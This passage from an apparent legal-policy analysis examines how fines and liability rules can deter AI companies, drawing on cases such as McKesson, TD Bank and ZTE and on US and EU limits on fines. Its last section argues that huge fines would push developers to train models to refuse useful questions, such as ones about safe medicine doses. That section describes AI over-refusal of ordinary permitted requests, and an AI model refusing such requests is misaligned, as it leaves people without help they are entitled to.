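If a seller is a subsidiary, the law can make its parent pay. American courts usually allow this only when the owners have abused the corporate form, for example by using the subsidiary to commit fraud. A statute could make a parent liable for any penalty that its AI subsidiary cannot pay. This would stop a company from using a subsidiary to limit its fines, as does the EU rule that bases the maximum GDPR fine on the whole group's turnover. The parent is also well placed to supervise the subsidiary, since it appoints the directors and approves the budget.

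The parent might respond by selling the risky business to an independent owner with few assets. Akey and Appel cite earlier research arguing that the threat of very large liabilities encourages companies to split up in this way. Investors may also hesitate to buy a majority of a start-up if they could then owe more than they invested.

Resellers usually have no rich parent company, but the developer that supplies their model sees the traffic and can close the account. Shavell's test for extending liability to another party is whether it has assets at stake and can control the conduct, and a large developer meets both conditions. If the developer owed the $150,000 that the reseller could not pay, it would have a reason to check the reseller's screening or do the screening itself. It would probably also drop some honest resellers that were too small to be worth checking.

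### Pooled cover and shared liability

The nuclear industry pools its risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large American reactor buys $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator owes up to about $166 million for each reactor it runs. The Act caps the industry's liability at the combined total, roughly $16 billion. PPC Land (2026) reports that the insurance pools paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

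The nuclear industry's pool spreads the cost over nearly 100 reactors. If five AI developers formed a pool with the same total, each would owe about $3 billion. Insurers, other operators and above all the government watch each nuclear operator. The operators set up their own inspection body after Three Mile Island, and government inspectors work at the plants.

Weil thinks this model suits AI badly. The cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but it leaves a company with no reason to prevent harm above that amount. Strict safety rules make up for this in nuclear power, but he argues that nobody can yet write such rules for AI. He adds that the cap and the rules together have almost entirely stifled nuclear development, so the AI industry might not like having both either.

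Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes a version without a fixed insurance pool. If one developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other leading developers would have to cover the rest. The proposal is based on the state funds that collect money from surviving insurers to pay the policyholders of failed ones. A formula would set each company's share using factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

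Suppose a developer causes $30 billion of damage and can pay only $10 billion. Four rivals, with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, would cover the remaining $20 billion by paying $8 billion, $6 billion, $4 billion and $2 billion. Each would then have a reason to worry about the others' safety. Friedman thinks they might share safety tools, agree on safety practices and third-party audits, or set up joint insurance, as many large American law firms have done. He suggests exempting this cooperation from antitrust law.

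Companies may have only a weak incentive to watch each other. If the chance of the $30 billion disaster is one in 1,000 a year, the expected cost to the company with the 20% share is $4 million a year. That would pay for a small team of auditors, but it would be unlikely to persuade the company to slow a rival's release if the dispute might expose its own practices. Outside auditors would also need access to each company's most valuable secrets.

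A developer might take more risks if rivals will pay. Friedman's main answer is to make the company that caused the harm spend everything it has first, leaving it no better off than in bankruptcy. He is unsure about applying this strictly, because a bankrupt developer's staff and models might go to somebody less careful. His alternatives include setting a fixed threshold and treating the rivals' payments as a loan that the company must repay. Either would give the company some protection that it lacks now.

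The proposed formula also measures size more than care. A developer that doubled its safety staff would not reduce its share, because the share depends on computing power and revenue. A better formula would include the results of independent audits. The scheme would also do little if courts rarely found the first company liable, as Friedman acknowledges, and it would work badly if the same disaster damaged the whole industry's value. It is better suited to compensation than to fines, because making careful companies help victims is easier to defend than making them pay another company's punishment.

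None of these remedies would enable every seller to pay for a trillion-dollar loss. Shavell's other suggestions, direct regulation and criminal penalties, do not depend on a company's wealth. A regulator can order a judgment-proof reseller to stop selling, or order the developer to stop supplying it, and prosecutors can threaten the reseller's owner with prison for a wilful crime.

### The Illinois shield

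These proposals are meant to make more money available to victims, but a bill in Illinois would have reduced what developers owed them. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in February 2026. It covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing power. According to PPC Land, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model.

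The bill defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a human did it. The shield would therefore not apply if a person used a model to help with an ordinary break-in, however large the loss. The developer could redact its reports to protect trade secrets, and could meet the bill's requirements by accepting the EU's safety rules or agreeing to federal testing.

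The table shows how the bill would have affected the large developer described above, which can pay up to $20 billion. It assumes that somebody used the developer's model to make a weapon, that the developer was careless but not reckless, and that without the bill a court would make the developer pay for all the damage.

| Property damage | Payment under ordinary liability | Payment under SB 3444 |
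|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| $5 billion | $5 billion | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $20 billion | Nothing |

Under the shield, the developer would have no financial reason to prevent the loss once the total reached $1 billion. A developer facing $900 million of damage would save $900 million if the damage grew by $100 million. The shield would make the most difference for losses of a few billion dollars, which the largest developers might be able to pay.

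OpenAI supported the bill. Its spokesperson, Jamie Radice, said the bill focused on reducing serious risks while allowing people and businesses in Illinois to use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for the company, argued that the country needed federal rules to avoid "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", and that state laws could help if they moved towards a national standard. The bill would have stopped applying if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

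Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, who handles the company's relations with state governments, said transparency laws should not give companies "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic backed another bill, SB 3261, which would have required public safety and child protection plans and an incident reporting system, and made developers liable for some serious harms to children.

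The best argument for a shield is that a company cannot insure against an unlimited loss, while a clear limit would let it plan and raise money. Price-Anderson sets such a limit, but in return operators must buy insurance, contribute to the pool and submit to inspection. SB 3444 called for published documents but did not require insurance and, as Munis notes, had no measure for enforcing the documents. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law does not usually require proof of intent or recklessness for highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case involving AI. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested compulsory insurance instead, partly because insurers would then have to work out how large the risks are.

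Cunningham told Politico in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping protection for developers, and the bill does not appear to have become law. In May the legislature instead passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, with broad support (Edinger, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The act requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risks, undergo independent audits every year (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026) and report risks from their models (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Auditors will watch the companies' conduct for Illinois, but an audit does not add to the money available if a company cannot pay.

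## Checking whether the fine is only a cost of doing business

A company that can afford a fine may find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to follow the rule. Officials can test for this by comparing what the company saves by breaking the rule with what it expects to pay in fines. They should count what the company will actually pay, which is often much less than the announced fine because companies negotiate discounts, appeal for years and sometimes never pay.

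Let *F* be the announced fine and *p*, as before, the chance that a rule-breaking sale ends in one. Let *s* be the share of the fine left after a settlement, *k* the chance that the state collects it, *n* the years until payment and *r* the yearly return the company earns on the money in the meantime. Complying is cheaper only if

*p* × *F* × *s* × *k* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*n* > saving per sale

Suppose the state announces a $500,000 fine against the company in the $2,000 example, which saves $300 a sale by not screening and pays a fine once in 500 sales. The announced fine averages $1,000 a sale. But if the company settles for half, pays four years later while earning 10% a year on the money, and has a one-in-five chance of never paying, the average cost drops to about $273 a sale. That is less than the $300 it saves, so the company keeps selling without screening. The announced fine would have to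 be above about $550,000 to make screening cheaper, not the $150,000 that the simple formula gives.

Columbia law professor John Coffee writes in *Crime and the Corporation* (2022) that this comparison is almost impossible to make in practice, because nobody knows how much misconduct goes undetected and estimates of the gain are often guesses. The saving from not screening customers is easier to estimate.

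### Signs that a fine has failed

When officials cannot do the calculation, they can look for signs that a past fine had no effect. The best sign is that the company broke the same rule again after paying, especially if it had promised to fix the problem. Repeat misconduct in general proves little about a large company. Coffee cites the Harvard professor Eugene Soltes, who studied the internal records of several multinationals and estimated at least two recorded cases of misconduct per company per week.

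A share price that doesn't fall when a fine is announced is weaker evidence than it seems that the fine is only a cost of doing business. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion, more than 200 times its previous record, and Facebook's shares rose 1.8% that day. Coffee finds that shares almost never fall when officials announce a penalty. But investors often react months earlier, when they first hear of an investigation, and a rise on the day may only mean that they had expected worse. The fine's size relative to the company's is more informative. Brandon Garrett, another law professor, found that fines on public companies between 2001 and 2012 averaged 0.04% of their market value.

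Money set aside for penalties is usually not a budget for breaking the law. Companies record a reserve once a loss is probable and they can estimate it, so the reserve normally appears after an investigation has begun. A forecast that included fines before anybody had broken the rule, or a bonus formula that ignored fines, would be much stronger evidence that a company treated them as a cost of doing business. The drug distributor McKesson (2009) showed its shareholders a figure for earnings per share that left out litigation charges. Many companies do this and it is lawful, but a fine would not reduce the pay of an executive paid according to such a figure.

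### McKesson

McKesson distributes medicines to American pharmacies, and federal law requires it to report suspicious orders for controlled drugs such as opioids. Its position is close to that of an AI company with a duty to screen, because corrupt pharmacies and drug rings did the harm and McKesson's failure was to keep supplying them.

The Drug Enforcement Administration warned McKesson in September 2005 about its sales to pharmacies that filled illegal online prescriptions. According to the Justice Department's *McKesson Corporation Agrees to Pay More than $13 Million to Settle Claims* (2008), the company still filled hundreds of suspicious orders without reporting them. It paid $13.25 million, under a law that allowed penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and promised to improve.

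McKesson then processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado between June 2008 and May 2013 and reported 16 as suspicious, according to the Justice Department's *McKesson Agrees to Pay Record $150 Million Settlement*. At a Massachusetts warehouse, the DEA (2017) found thousands of opioid orders more than ten times the average size, none of which McKesson had reported.

The Washington Post, in a joint investigation with *60 Minutes*, obtained a 2015 memo in which a DEA official wrote that the 2008 agreement had "neither rehabilitated nor deterred" McKesson. Investigators wanted a fine of more than $1 billion and a criminal case, but the government settled for $150 million in January 2017. McKesson also had to suspend sales of controlled drugs from four distribution centres and accept an independent monitor. The company denied any crime, and the former US attorney in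 Denver said investigators had not brought him adequate evidence of one.

The second penalty was 11 times the first, but it was only about a week and a half of profit if Senator Maggie Hassan was right that McKesson made $100 million a week. Lawsuits by states and local governments later led to much larger payments. McKesson's *Commitments and Contingent Liabilities* (2026), a note to its accounts, puts its part of the main national settlement at $7.9 billion, payable by 2038 without any admission of wrongdoing. Because the payments are spread out, McKesson would need only about $4.1 billion at the outset to cover them if it paid in 18 equal yearly instalments and earned 8% a year on the money not yet paid.

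The next table compares each payment with the company's revenue and with the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation uses as the value of a life.

| McKesson's payment | Share of a year's revenue | Equivalent number of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| $13.25 million in 2008 | 0.01% | Fewer than one |
| $150 million in 2017 | About 0.08% | About 11 |
| $512 million for opioid settlements in the year to March 2026 | 0.13% | About 36 |
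| $7.9 billion in total, by 2038 | | About 556 |

The revenue column makes the payments look smaller than they were, because a distributor keeps only a small share of its sales as profit. The harm column is uncertain because nobody knows how many deaths to attribute to McKesson. The Washington Post puts deaths from prescription opioids at nearly 200,000 between 2000 and 2016. The $7.9 billion would match the harm only if McKesson was responsible for less than 0.3% of those deaths.

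### TD Bank

TD Bank also had a duty to watch its customers. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and related charges, and agreed to pay several US agencies about $3.09 billion, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2024), a law firm's blog. Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024) reports that the bank had deliberately left transactions totalling about $18.3 trillion out of its automatic monitoring over six years.

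The Justice Department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* describes a bank that chose to save money on its controls. For nearly ten years it did not update them to deal with known risks, while senior executives stuck to what they called a "flat cost paradigm". It is unclear how much the bank saved. If it saved $100 million a year for ten years, the $3.09 billion penalty would have outweighed the saving only if the bank had expected at least a one-in-three chance of being caught.

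TD's penalty was large relative to the harm. The head of the bank's main regulator said that its employees had helped launder hundreds of millions of dollars, so the bank paid several times that sum. Fortune (2024) reports that TD had already put aside more than $3 billion in the preceding months, partly by selling some of its shares in the broker Charles Schwab.

The regulator also capped the assets of TD's two US banks at $434 billion. It can make them shrink by up to 7%, or about $30 billion, if they miss the deadlines for fixing their controls, according to ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty*. Unlike a fine, an asset cap costs a company more each year it delays reform. If TD's US banks would otherwise have grown by 5% a year and earned 1% on their assets, the cap would cost them about $217 million in the first year, $445 million in the second and $684 million in the third.

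### Reputation

Some companies lose far more from the bad publicity than from the fine. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 companies that the US stock market regulator pursued for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The future income these companies lost because of their damaged reputations, through lower sales and more expensive financing, was more than 7.5 times all the legal penalties combined.

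That ratio probably does not hold in the $2,000 example. If it did, a fine of about $18,000 would make screening worthwhile, because the company would lose another $132,000 through damage to its reputation. But investors deceived about a company's profits have an obvious reason to charge it more for capital, while somebody who uses a chatbot to write emails has much less reason to leave because another customer used it to rob strangers. The businesses that buy most of a developer's output may care more, particularly if they fear for their own data.

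Coffee describes how companies can also limit the publicity by settling before prosecutors bring charges, or by signing deferred prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors hold off as long as the company meets certain conditions. A regulator that wants reputational damage to be part of the penalty should name the product and publish a detailed account of what the company did. It should not reduce the fine on the assumption that the market will make up the difference.

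### Fines that nobody has collected

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has imposed some of the largest privacy fines in the world and collected almost none of the money. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) reports that companies had paid €20 million of the €4.04 billion levied over six years, or about 0.5%, up from €19.9 million a little over a year earlier. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, gives most of the yearly figures.

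| Year of the fine | Fines imposed | Paid by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €785,000 | €75,000 |
| 2021 | €225 million | €800,000 |
| 2022 | Just over €1 billion | €17 million |
| 2023 | €1.55 billion | €815,000 |
| 2024 | €652 million | €582,500 |
| 2025 | More than €530 million | €125,000 |

The commission says that most of these cases are under appeal in the Irish courts, so many of the companies may pay in the end. But delay alone saves them money. The 2023 total includes the €1.2 billion fine against Meta described earlier. If Meta earns 8% a year on that money, then loses its appeal and pays after five years, the fine will have cost it the equivalent of about €817 million in 2023, a saving of nearly a third before legal fees.

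A legislature can remove most of what a company gains from a slow appeal by charging interest on the fine from the date of the decision, at a rate close to what the company earns. It can also make the company deposit the fine while the courts hear the appeal. Neither measure takes away the company's right to appeal. The European Commission has a similar rule in antitrust cases, where a company that appeals has to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee.

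### Evidence that money deters

Fines look ineffective partly because cases such as McKesson's are the ones that make the news. A company that read about the 2008 settlement and fixed its own monitoring would not appear in any list of offenders. A senior DEA official told The Washington Post that the 2017 penalty had made McKesson and other distributors more diligent about reporting suspicious orders. The claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence because the official was defending the agency's own settlement.

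Better evidence comes from the Texas oil wells described in the previous section, where water protection violations fell by about a quarter once operators had to put up money in advance. The state or an insurer had a claim on that money before anything went wrong, so the operators could not settle for less or appeal for years. Fines probably deter companies that expect to pay them promptly and in full. McKesson had reason to expect neither, since its first penalty came nearly three years after the DEA's warning and equalled a little over an hour of its revenue.

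Discounts on fines are another weak point. Coffee reports estimates that a compliance programme can cut a company's criminal fine by as much as 95%. Companies rush to adopt these programmes, which are easy to write, but rarely report themselves. McKesson had such a programme after 2008 and did not follow it. A regulator should give the discount only for checks that an auditor has tested.

### Taking the profit and raising the fine for repeats

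Disgorgement is the easiest of the other sanctions to budget for because, as the first section explained, a company gives up its profit only when caught. It is a useful addition to a fine when officials can trace the profit to particular sales, and it does little harm to anyone except the company's owners, who should not have had the money. TD forfeited about $452 million on top of its $1.43 billion criminal fine (Morgan, 2024, *TD Bank pleads guilty and receives $1.8 billion in penalties*).

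Many laws set a higher penalty for a second violation. This works if the first penalty is high enough but can backfire if it isn't. Suppose the company in the example pays $50,000 for its first penalised case, $100,000 for its second and $200,000 for its third, with 500 unscreened sales before each one. Screening costs $150,000 per 500 sales, so the company skips it until it has paid twice. By then it has saved $300,000 and paid $150,000 in penalties, and ten of its customers have caused victims $100 million of harm. Resellers can also avoid the increase by closing and reopening under another name, unless the violation record is tied to the owners.

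### Stopping the company from trading

In 2017 the Chinese telecoms equipment maker ZTE agreed to penalties of about $1.19 billion for breaking US sanctions and export rules. The Commerce Department suspended part of that sum and a denial order that would have barred ZTE from taking part in exports. The settlement required ZTE to submit six audit reports, according to the department's *Order Activating Denial Order*. ZTE then paid bonuses to staff and managers involved in the violations, which the law firm Akin Gump describes as a breach of the agreed terms.

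In April 2018 the department activated the order, which barred American companies from supplying ZTE with even ordinary parts and software. The law firm note *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018) says this threatened to put the company out of business. Within eight weeks ZTE had agreed to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replace its management and accept a compliance team for ten years. The department lifted the order in July, after the escrow deposit (Commerce Department, 2018).

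A billion-dollar settlement had not stopped ZTE from rewarding the people responsible, but a few weeks without American parts led it to change its whole management. The order worked because ZTE could not build its products without its American suppliers, but it hurt those suppliers too. Compliance Week notes that the chipmaker Qualcomm sold ZTE critical parts, and phone networks that used ZTE's equipment were also at risk. When a sanction does this much damage to others, officials come under pressure to lift it, and a company that expects them to give in will fear it less. A suspended order, like the one against Applied Materials, hurts nobody unless the company offends again.

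McKesson's negotiations also suggest which sanctions companies fear. According to The Washington Post, its lawyer called it a "dealbreaker" when the government asked the company to surrender its registrations for some warehouses. McKesson would have lost state accreditations and had to reapply. The company and some officials argued that harsher action would interrupt supplies to veterans, but DEA staff answered that rival distributors could take over the contract. The same argument would come up if a regulator tried to suspend an AI model that hospitals or government agencies use, and the answer would depend on how quickly they could switch to another model.

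For a seller of model access, the closest equivalents are a ban on new customers until screening works and an order to withdraw a model, as the US government made Anthropic do with two of its models in June 2026. The ban is gentler because existing customers keep their service. In the $2,000 example, a 90-day ban that blocked 500 sales would cost the company $350,000 in lost profit, more than twice the $150,000 it saved. The ban takes effect immediately, so there is no settlement discount and nothing to collect, and it works even on a reseller with no assets. It would also burden honest buyers, who would have to wait or buy elsewhere.

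### Outside monitors

A monitor makes it more likely that officials will discover the next violation, so a smaller fine can deter it. McKesson's settlement specified penalties for breaking its new compliance terms, so if the monitor found a violation, the company could owe a penalty without a new lawsuit.

Like insurers, monitors can check screening records more easily than the quality of a model's testing, unless they have technical staff. It also matters who appoints them, because a monitor who hopes for more work from companies has a reason to be lenient. The Commerce Department selected the coordinators on ZTE's ten-year team, and they answered to the department, according to AJOT's *ZTE Board, Management Changes and Strictest BIS Compliance Requirements Ever*. The company normally pays for the monitor, so outsiders bear little of the cost. However, a monitor at an AI developer would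 see customers' private data and would need strict rules about it.

### Making managers pay

A fine may cost shareholders a great deal and the employees responsible nothing. The Washington Post calculated that McKesson's $150 million fine was only about $50 million more than its chief executive's pay for the previous year. Prosecuting the executives responsible would punish them directly, and a prison sentence can't be passed on to customers. Prosecution works when documents show who made the decision.

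Penalties often don't reach senior managers. Coffee explains that these managers can pressure junior staff to cut corners while taking care not to know the details, and that companies sometimes offer prosecutors a junior employee in exchange for lenient treatment. After Boeing settled the criminal case over its 737 Max aircraft, prosecutors charged a former test pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

Coffee proposes penalizing senior managers as a group. A court that convicts a company can put it on probation, and could limit its top executives' share options and bonuses during that time. Prosecutors would not have to prove what each executive knew, and every executive would have a reason to stop a colleague from breaking the law. Some managers who had done nothing wrong would lose money. Critics also expect good executives to leave, though Coffee doubts that many would, because much of their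 value lies in knowing their own company. The larger obstacle is that prosecutors with small budgets may be unable to insist on this penalty.

### Fines paid in shares

Coffee (1981) proposed in *No Soul to Damn* a way to impose a very large fine without taking cash from the company. The company would issue new shares to a fund for crime victims, and the fund's trustee would sell them. If a company has nine million shares and issues another million, the fund owns 10% of it and every existing holding is worth about 10% less. The company keeps its cash, so it has no new reason to dismiss staff or miss payments to its lenders.

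A fine paid in shares can be much larger than a cash fine because a company's market value is usually far more than the money it could raise quickly. Suppose investors value the large developer from the previous section, which could pay at most $20 billion, at $500 billion. A $20 billion cash fine might ruin it, while the same fine in shares would give the fund about 4% of the company. Managers would suffer too, because the fine would reduce the value of their share options and a large block of shares on the market would make a hostile takeover easier.

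Coffee would use the share price from before the indictment to work out how many shares the company owes. If the developer's value had halved in the meantime, as it might after a disaster, the fund's shares would be worth about $10 billion, not $20 billion. If the company had become worthless, the shares would be too, so a fine paid in shares raises the limit on what a company can pay but does not remove it.

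Shareholders bear nearly all the cost, including those who bought after the violation and never profited from it. Coffee accepts this because shareholders can press for better controls and sue the managers responsible. That argument is reasonable for a public company in which a few investment funds hold most of the votes, but weaker for an AI start-up whose founders keep control whatever the other shareholders want, and whose ordinary employees take part of their pay in shares. A court would also have to value a private company from its last fundraising round, and that valuation may be a year old and far too high after an accident. According to Coffee, Scotland and Australia have studied the idea and drafted legislation, but the United States has not taken any steps towards it.

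## Keeping the fine lawful and avoiding too much deterrence

A judge can strike down a fine even if it is the right size to deter. In the $2,000 example, the fine that removes the profit is 250 times the price of the sale, and the one that matches the harm is 25,000 times the price. A company's lawyers would call both fines excessive. Whether they would win depends on what the court compares the fine with and whether a legislature set it in advance.

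### The American limit on fines

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "excessive fines". The Supreme Court first applied that clause in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Hosep Bajakajian had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. He had obtained the money lawfully and meant to repay a lawful debt with it, but the statute required anyone convicted of wilfully failing to report cash to forfeit the whole sum. The Court held that a punitive forfeiture is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offence, and that forfeiting the full $357,144 would be.

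The justices noted that Bajakajian had only failed to file a report and was not a money launderer, drug trafficker or tax evader, the law's main targets. The forfeiture was 71 times the $5,000 maximum fine under the sentencing guidelines. The government had lost only information. It argued that taking exactly the unreported sum was inherently proportionate, but the justices disagreed, because a drug dealer who smuggles out $12,000 may do more harm than Bajakajian did with 30 times as much. Similarly, the price of a $2,000 subscription is a poor guide to how serious it was to sell it.

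The Supreme Court chose the gross disproportion test over a stricter standard because legislatures have the first say on punishment and judges cannot measure the gravity of an offense precisely. In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the Court extended the Excessive Fines Clause to the states, including California, New York and Florida, and confirmed that a forfeiture counts as a fine if it is even partly meant to punish.

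A state therefore cannot avoid the clause by calling a fine something else. In August 2025 a New York appeals court threw out an order that Donald Trump give up $355 million, which had grown to more than $500 million with interest, for inflating his assets in statements to lenders. According to Fortune (2025), two of the judges called this disgorgement an excessive fine, although ABA Journal describes the outcome as a compromise among five judges who disagreed about the whole case. A regulator seeking an AI company's profits should be able to trace them to particular sales.

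### When the fine dwarfs the loss

The closest tests of very high ratios of penalty to loss come from the False Claims Act, which sets a penalty for each false bill sent to the government. In *Yates v. Pinellas* (2021), the Eleventh Circuit upheld penalties of 1,558 times the government's loss. Pinellas Hematology & Oncology, a Florida clinic, had run laboratory tests at a site that lacked the right certificate. When Medicare rejected its claims, the clinic altered the information and resubmitted them. The government lost $755.54. A jury found 214 violations, and at the statutory minimum of $5,500 each the penalties came to $1,177,000. The court gave great weight to the range of penalties Congress had set, and reasoned that fraud damages public confidence in Medicare as well as its budget.

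By contrast, a Texas judge cut a much larger minimum penalty of nearly $300 million, about 100 times the damage, to roughly $8 million, or $378.18 a claim, according to the law firm Sidley. A Minnesota judge cut a $490 million award to $217 million. But in August 2025 a Pennsylvania judge left a $290 million judgment intact, partly because it exceeded the actual damage by a ratio of only about two to one (Sidley's *Court Refuses to Reduce $290 Million FCA Judgment* (2025)).

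The ratio alone does not explain these results, since the ratio upheld in Florida was about 15 times the one rejected in Texas. Judges seem more willing to accept a high ratio when the total is modest. A pending appeal by the drug maker Janssen may settle more of the question. Janssen is contesting a judgment of about $1.6 billion, including $1.28 billion in penalties, and argues that the ten-to-one ratio of penalties to damages is excessive (Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit, CVS Take Aim at Big False Claims Act Judgments*). The appeals court had heard the case by April 2026 (National Law Review's *The Third Circuit Joins the FCA Constitutionality Debate* (2026)) but does not appear to have ruled as of early December.

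The table compares two fines from the $2,000 example with the quantities a court might consider. It again assumes 500 unscreened sales and five harmful cases, one of which the state penalises.

| Compared with | $500,000 fine | $50 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one sale ($2,000) | 250 times | 25,000 times |
| Profit on 500 sales ($500,000) | Equal | 100 times |
| Harm in the penalised case ($10 million) | One-twentieth | 5 times |
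| Harm in all five cases ($50 million) | One-hundredth | Equal |
| A legal maximum of $1 million | Half | 50 times |

The $500,000 fine looks safe on every measure except its size relative to the sale price, which matters least. The $50 million fine is defensible if the state can prove the $10 million loss and a statute allows a fine that large. Without such a statute, a judge may well object that the company is paying for four other cases that nobody has proved.

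A legislature can help keep the fine lawful by writing down its reasons for the amount. It might state that selling without screening exposes the public to severe misuse, estimate the loss, and set a maximum of five times that amount because officials will discover only some cases. The forfeiture in Bajakajian failed partly because the Supreme Court found no link between the amount and any injury. A stated link matters most for near misses, where there is no actual loss to compare with the fine.

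Legislative approval does not guarantee that a fine will survive in court, though. Congress had ordered the forfeiture in Bajakajian's case, and the Texas judge went below a statutory minimum. The most vulnerable design is probably a fixed minimum multiplied by a very large count, like the per-query penalty that reached $20 billion for $50 million of harm. Like the forfeiture in *Bajakajian*, California's $1 million maximum fine for an unreported safety incident punishes a failure to report, but it seems much safer because it covers the companies the legislature had in mind and the missing information could concern a catastrophe.

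### Punitive damages

The Excessive Fines Clause covers payments to the government. When a jury awards punitive damages to a victim, the constitutional guarantee of due process limits the amount. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would be lawful. It allowed exceptions, such as for an especially bad act that caused only a small financial loss.

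If punitive damages can be at most nine times compensation, the company pays at most ten times the harm in each case it loses. Its payments can therefore cover the whole harm on average only if at least one harmful case in ten ends in an award. If only one in 20 does, lawsuits would leave half of the harm unpaid for, even if every winning plaintiff received the maximum.

Courts may count potential as well as actual harm when assessing punitive damages. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a $19,000 loss, partly because the victim would have lost far more if the defendant's scheme had worked. That helps Weil's proposal only a little, because most of the people at risk from the catastrophes he considers would not be parties to the lawsuit.

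### Who decides: the right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in federal civil cases of the kind common-law courts traditionally heard. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud through in-house proceedings. No jury decided the facts in those proceedings, and the agency could collect the penalties by garnishing wages.

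AT&T and Verizon then used the same argument against the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had fined them about $57 million and $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. The Supreme Court ruled against them 8–1 in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026). A company can ignore an FCC fine, and the Justice Department then has five years to sue and must prove the case to a jury without relying on the agency's findings. Justice Thomas agreed about the jury right, but would have returned the companies' money because they had paid believing they had to.

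The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that Congress could copy this arrangement in other laws. An agency would investigate and propose a fine, and a court would make it binding. This would weaken the threat of a fine, because the Justice Department may decline to sue. If it took up only half of the agency's cases in the $2,000 example, the fine that makes screening worthwhile would rise from $150,000 to $300,000. Congress could avoid this by letting the agency bring its own lawsuits. It could also let companies choose between the agency and a court, so that a company that chose the agency would voluntarily give up its right to a jury.

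The ruling also complicates the remedy for slow payment described in the previous section. The justices relied on there being no interest on an unpaid FCC fine and no penalty for refusing to pay. If a federal agency charged interest from the date of its own decision, or demanded a deposit, its order might become binding and so require a jury trial first. Charging interest from the date of a court judgment should avoid this problem.

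Some fines may not need a jury. The Congressional Research Service lists foreign commerce among the areas in which agencies can traditionally decide cases themselves, which probably covers many export-control penalties. A duty to screen customers has no obvious common-law equivalent, so an agency might also be able to fine violations without a jury. A false claim about safety looks much more like the fraud in *Jarkesy*, so a federal fine for one would probably need a jury. The Seventh Amendment does not bind the states, and the attorneys general of California and New York have to go to court for their penalties anyway.

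### Limits in the European Union

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires penalties to be proportionate to the offence, and large administrative fines often count as criminal penalties for this purpose. EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine the Commission imposes under the AI Act, so a company can contest the amount as well as the finding of a violation.

In *Maksimovic* (2019), the EU's top court rejected Austrian fines for missing employment papers. The fines had a minimum for each worker, grew with the number of workers and had no overall ceiling. Counting violations per customer could face the same objection in Europe unless the law also capped the total, as the AI Act does at 3% of turnover.

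The Charter also forbids punishing anyone twice for the same offence, which could matter when a single failure at an AI company breaks both the AI Act and the GDPR. The rule is not absolute. Belgium's postal regulator fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million over its discounts, and the competition authority later fined it €37.4 million. In 2022 the EU's top court said that two such proceedings can be lawful if clear rules make them foreseeable, the authorities coordinate, and the combined punishment is no harsher than the offence deserves.

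American companies have less protection of this kind. The bar on double jeopardy covers only criminal punishment, so Florida and California can each seek civil penalties from OpenAI over related conduct. A legislature that bases its fine on the whole national harm should deduct what other governments have already collected for that harm, so that the company doesn't pay for it several times.

### What too large a fine can do

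A lawful fine can still do damage. Ramakrishnan gives the most detailed account of how this could happen with AI. That argument is mainly about strict liability, but a very large fine for any harmful outcome would create similar incentives.

The main worry is that companies will withdraw useful services, because developers pay for the harm their models cause but collect only part of the benefit. Suppose that answering a question about safe doses of a medicine earns the developer one cent, is worth $5 to the person who asks, and has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $1, so answering leaves people $4 better off on average. A developer who pays for all of the harm loses an average of 99 cents per answer and will train the model to refuse. Weil would use subsidies in such cases. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy does not help, because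 the developer receives it whether or not the model answers the question.

The objection that large fines deter too much is strong when a fine depends on the model's output, but much weaker when it depends on customer screening, because a $300 check puts little burden on an honest buyer.

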